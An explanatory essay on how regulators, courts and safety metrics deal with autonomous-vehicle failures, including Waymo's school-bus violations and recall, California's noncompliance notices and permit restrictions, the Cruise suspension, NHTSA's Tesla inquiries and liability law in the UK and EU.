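Violations continued after every car had the update. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, a district official cited one on December 1 as proof that the changes had not solved the problem. By mid-January the district's total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

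At least one of the later cases had a different cause, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. It sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

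The November fix could therefore have worked as Waymo described and still not have prevented this violation, because the car stopped correctly and then acted on a wrong answer from remote staff. Fixing that requires better training for those staff, a clearer picture on their screens, or a rule that the car stays stopped whenever its own cameras show an extended stop arm.

The recall may also have missed earlier causes. FOX 7 Austin dates the first violations to the opening week of school in August, but Waymo says the defect first appeared in the August 20 release, which most cars received in mid-September. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from September 25. If the district's dates are right, something else probably caused the first violations.

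NHTSA opened a recall query last month to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal, the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The query could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

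### How to tell whether a fix worked

Most incidents came after the fix, but that doesn't settle whether the fix worked. The period before it lasted about three months and the period after it nearly a year, during which Waymo's fleet grew. Even a fix that halved the risk could leave more incidents after it than before.

The early counts from Austin are inconclusive too. The district had recorded 1.5 violations a week before the fix. It then recorded five more in about five school weeks, allowing for holidays. The old rate would have produced seven or eight in that time, but even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer.

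A reviewer needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Suppose Waymo's cars in a city met 1,000 stopped buses a month before an update and passed 6 of them illegally. If the fleet then doubled, met 2,000 buses a month and still passed 6 illegally, the risk per encounter would have halved. By the rule of three, the operator would need 3,000 encounters without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in 1,000, which would take about six weeks at 2,000 encounters a month.

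"No citations" is a weaker measure, because someone has to see a violation and act on it before there is a citation. Waymo found the September 22 case through its own monitoring, and nobody had cited the car. Waymo could presumably search its logs the same way for every encounter since November 2025 and give NHTSA both numbers.

A gradual rollout allows a cleaner comparison. Between November 5 and 17, some Waymos had the new software while others drove the same streets without it. Comparing the two groups would remove the effects of season, school timetable and fleet size, although twelve days might yield too few violations to be sure. Counting near misses as well, such as cars that began to creep forward, would add data.

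The reviewer should also check whether the remedy causes new harm. It stops a car from making way for a priority vehicle if doing so means passing a stopped school bus. This is surely right most of the time, but an ambulance might now wait behind more robotaxis. Since an ordinary release caused the defect, the operator should also replay old failures in simulation before each new release.

A fix can easily fall short, as it did with Waymo's cars in construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo's June 2026 recall report described more than a dozen cars entering closed freeway work zones. NHTSA recorded that Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it developed a remedy. This removed the danger at once, but the driverless fleet produced no evidence about whether new software worked until freeway service resumed in late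 July. In November, three cars drove into another closure. An operator could reopen a few freeways first, with people behind the wheel, and count encounters with work zones before reopening the rest.

### California's notice of noncompliance

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. The notice goes to the company that makes the driving system, since no driver is present to receive a ticket. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), after a traffic stop the officer can tell the remote operator about the notice and leave it with the car's registration papers. Otherwise the officer sends it to the company.

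The company then has 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer asks for a priority review because the car seemed to endanger people. The instructions don't require the company to explain or fix anything by then. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. The DMV can also take these steps after investigating the violation.

Critics object that a notice carries no fine and no points, as Newser's *California Will Start Ticketing Driverless Cars* recounts. Judging by Waymo's parking tickets, a fine of a few hundred dollars would probably achieve little. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman says in Gadget Review's *California Cops Can Finally Ticket Driverless Cars* that the notice goes to the manufacturer because the manufacturer is "responsible for correcting the behavior".

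A more serious weakness is that a notice may lead to nothing. Notices are useful mainly because they put police observations from all over the state in one file, where the DMV can see when officers in five cities have reported the same illegal turn. If the DMV published the number of notices by company and type of violation, and required a written explanation of the cause within a month, people could tell whether anybody had acted on the notices.

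No public count of the notices seems to have appeared in the first five months, so it is unclear how often police have used them. Police may not have issued a notice even when a Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in November. The DMV cited that incident when it restricted Waymo's permits, but its published explanation doesn't mention a notice.

### Restricting or suspending a permit

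The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways six days after the work-zone incident of November 5. NHTSA was much slower, opening its query on school buses almost a year after Waymo finished the fix.

The state also put the burden of proof on the company. In a disputed recall, NHTSA has to show a defect, but the DMV's restriction stays until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports, while Groveman described "recurring incursions" in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The DMV has given no date for a decision and hasn't published a test that the cars must pass, so it is unclear how much evidence is enough.

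California could not have imposed such a narrow restriction three years earlier. In August 2023, robotaxis from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly paper, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV limit a fleet's size, area and speed, and the weather it drives in.

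The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, two months after that agreement, because it considered the cars unsafe and because it said Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The suspension followed a crash on October 2 in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise staff met the DMV the next day, but the department later said that it had seen video only up to the car's first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

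Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm it hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full recording in several meetings, over a poor internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging. The firm did not conclude that staff had meant to deceive the DMV, but they plainly let officials leave with a false impression.

The crash alone might have delayed Cruise by a few weeks. Cruise could correct the dangerous manoeuvre with software, and in November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. But it had no comparable way to restore the DMV's trust. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. These sums were small for a company on which GM had spent billions, and the lost permit mattered far more. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business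 in December 2024.

The DMV also had safety reasons, so candour might not have saved the permit. But a regulator that relies on a company's data to judge its software has little choice but to stop the cars once it no longer believes the company.

### The federal investigations of Tesla

NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's driver assistance for much longer than Waymo's school-bus problem. Its main inquiries ask different questions and are at different stages:

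| Inquiry | Question | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic law | Does Full Self-Driving run red lights, drive on the wrong side or misuse lanes? | Preliminary evaluation since October 2025, covering about 2.88 million vehicles |
| Poor visibility | Does the software notice when glare, fog or dust blinds its cameras, and warn the driver in time? | Opened in October 2024 and raised to an engineering analysis in March 2026, covering about 3.2 million vehicles |
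| Autopilot remedy | Did a December 2023 update keep drivers attentive? | Recall query since April 2024, covering about 2 million vehicles |

None of the three inquiries seems to have led to a new recall so far. The visibility inquiry is closest, because it has reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA asks for a recall. But a recall over visibility would not change what the cars do at a red light on a clear day, or how fast they go in "Mad Max" mode. NHTSA would address those behaviors in the traffic-law inquiry, if it pursues them at all.

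The Autopilot case resembles the school bus case. Tesla updated about 2 million cars to add warnings for inattentive drivers, and NHTSA then learned of crashes in cars that had the update. The agency noted that owners could undo part of the fix. The effect of a fix for a supervised fleet depends on how drivers use it, so it is harder to measure than in a fleet without drivers.

### What courts can do

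The best-known verdict on driver assistance is the $243 million award against Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, a man driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The families argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on roads with cross traffic, because it had not designed the system for them. Tesla's choice about where Autopilot could run affected every car with the same software.

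In August 2025 the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Tesla settled at least two other Autopilot suits the next month, on confidential terms. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the damages could still change.

The verdict gives every operator a financial reason to reconsider its operating limits, but reaching it took six years and required lawyers who could afford to recover data from the car and pay experts to interpret it. Someone with a broken wrist could hardly bring such a case, because the experts would cost more than the claim is worth.

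Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed a simpler test. The law would hold the software to the same duty of care as a human driver and make its manufacturer pay when it breaches that duty. An injured cyclist would need to show only that a reasonable driver would have left more room, without finding the defect in the code. The test would have suited the Santa Monica crash, because a court could ask whether a careful person would drive at 17 mph past a school at drop-off time.

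The proposal would make ordinary cases much fairer to victims. It is less suited to small statistical harms, because a court would look at one crash at a time. The court may find a five-second gap reasonable in each case, even if the fleet's switch from 5.5 seconds causes several more injuries a year.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government order a company to correct a problem or make amends for harm it caused, fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. Giving false safety information or withholding safety information can be a crime, with a heavier penalty if somebody is killed or seriously injured. That offence would cover conduct like what the DMV accused Cruise of. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, so nobody has yet tested these powers on a fleet.

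New EU rules on product liability apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They explicitly count software as a product and hold a manufacturer liable for defects in later updates under its control. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. The court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the injury when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. This should help people injured by a neural network that nobody can interpret. Cars already on the market mostly stay under the old rules from 1985.

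### Lawful but unfair choices

None of these tools works well against a policy that harms people without breaking a rule or injuring anyone. For example, an operator could send fifty empty cars an hour down one residential street, as residents say happened in Palo Alto and Atlanta, while every car obeys the law.

NHTSA could not order a recall unless the traffic created an unreasonable safety risk. A police officer would have no violation to report. California can restrict a permit only on public safety grounds, so noise and headlights would not be enough. The EU rules cover death, injury, and damage to property or data, and a resident who has lost sleep would usually struggle to show any of these. Holding the software to the standard of a careful driver would not help either, because each car drives carefully.

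Nuisance law comes closer, because it covers unreasonable interference with people's use of their homes. Santa Monica used it to win its temporary order against Waymo's charging lots. But a charging lot is private land with one operator, and a court may be much less willing to call ordinary driving on a public street a nuisance.

Britain's permits for automated passenger services may offer a better answer. A company that wants to run a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, and the permit can carry conditions. A council could refuse consent until the company accepted a limit on empty trips, though it would have to foresee the problem before the service began.

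It is slightly easier for regulators to act when a planner divides risk unfairly. If a fleet passes cyclists lawfully but closer than it needs to, the European clause on people outside the vehicle gives an approval authority grounds to object. Britain's draft principle on disproportionate risk could do the same once it is final. In the United States, NHTSA would have to argue that the extra risk to cyclists was a defect, even if the fleet injured fewer of them than human drivers do.

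For routing, a city would first need the power to limit empty passes. It could then use the operator's own logs to prove each breach, and set the penalty for each extra pass higher than the cost of sending the car another way.
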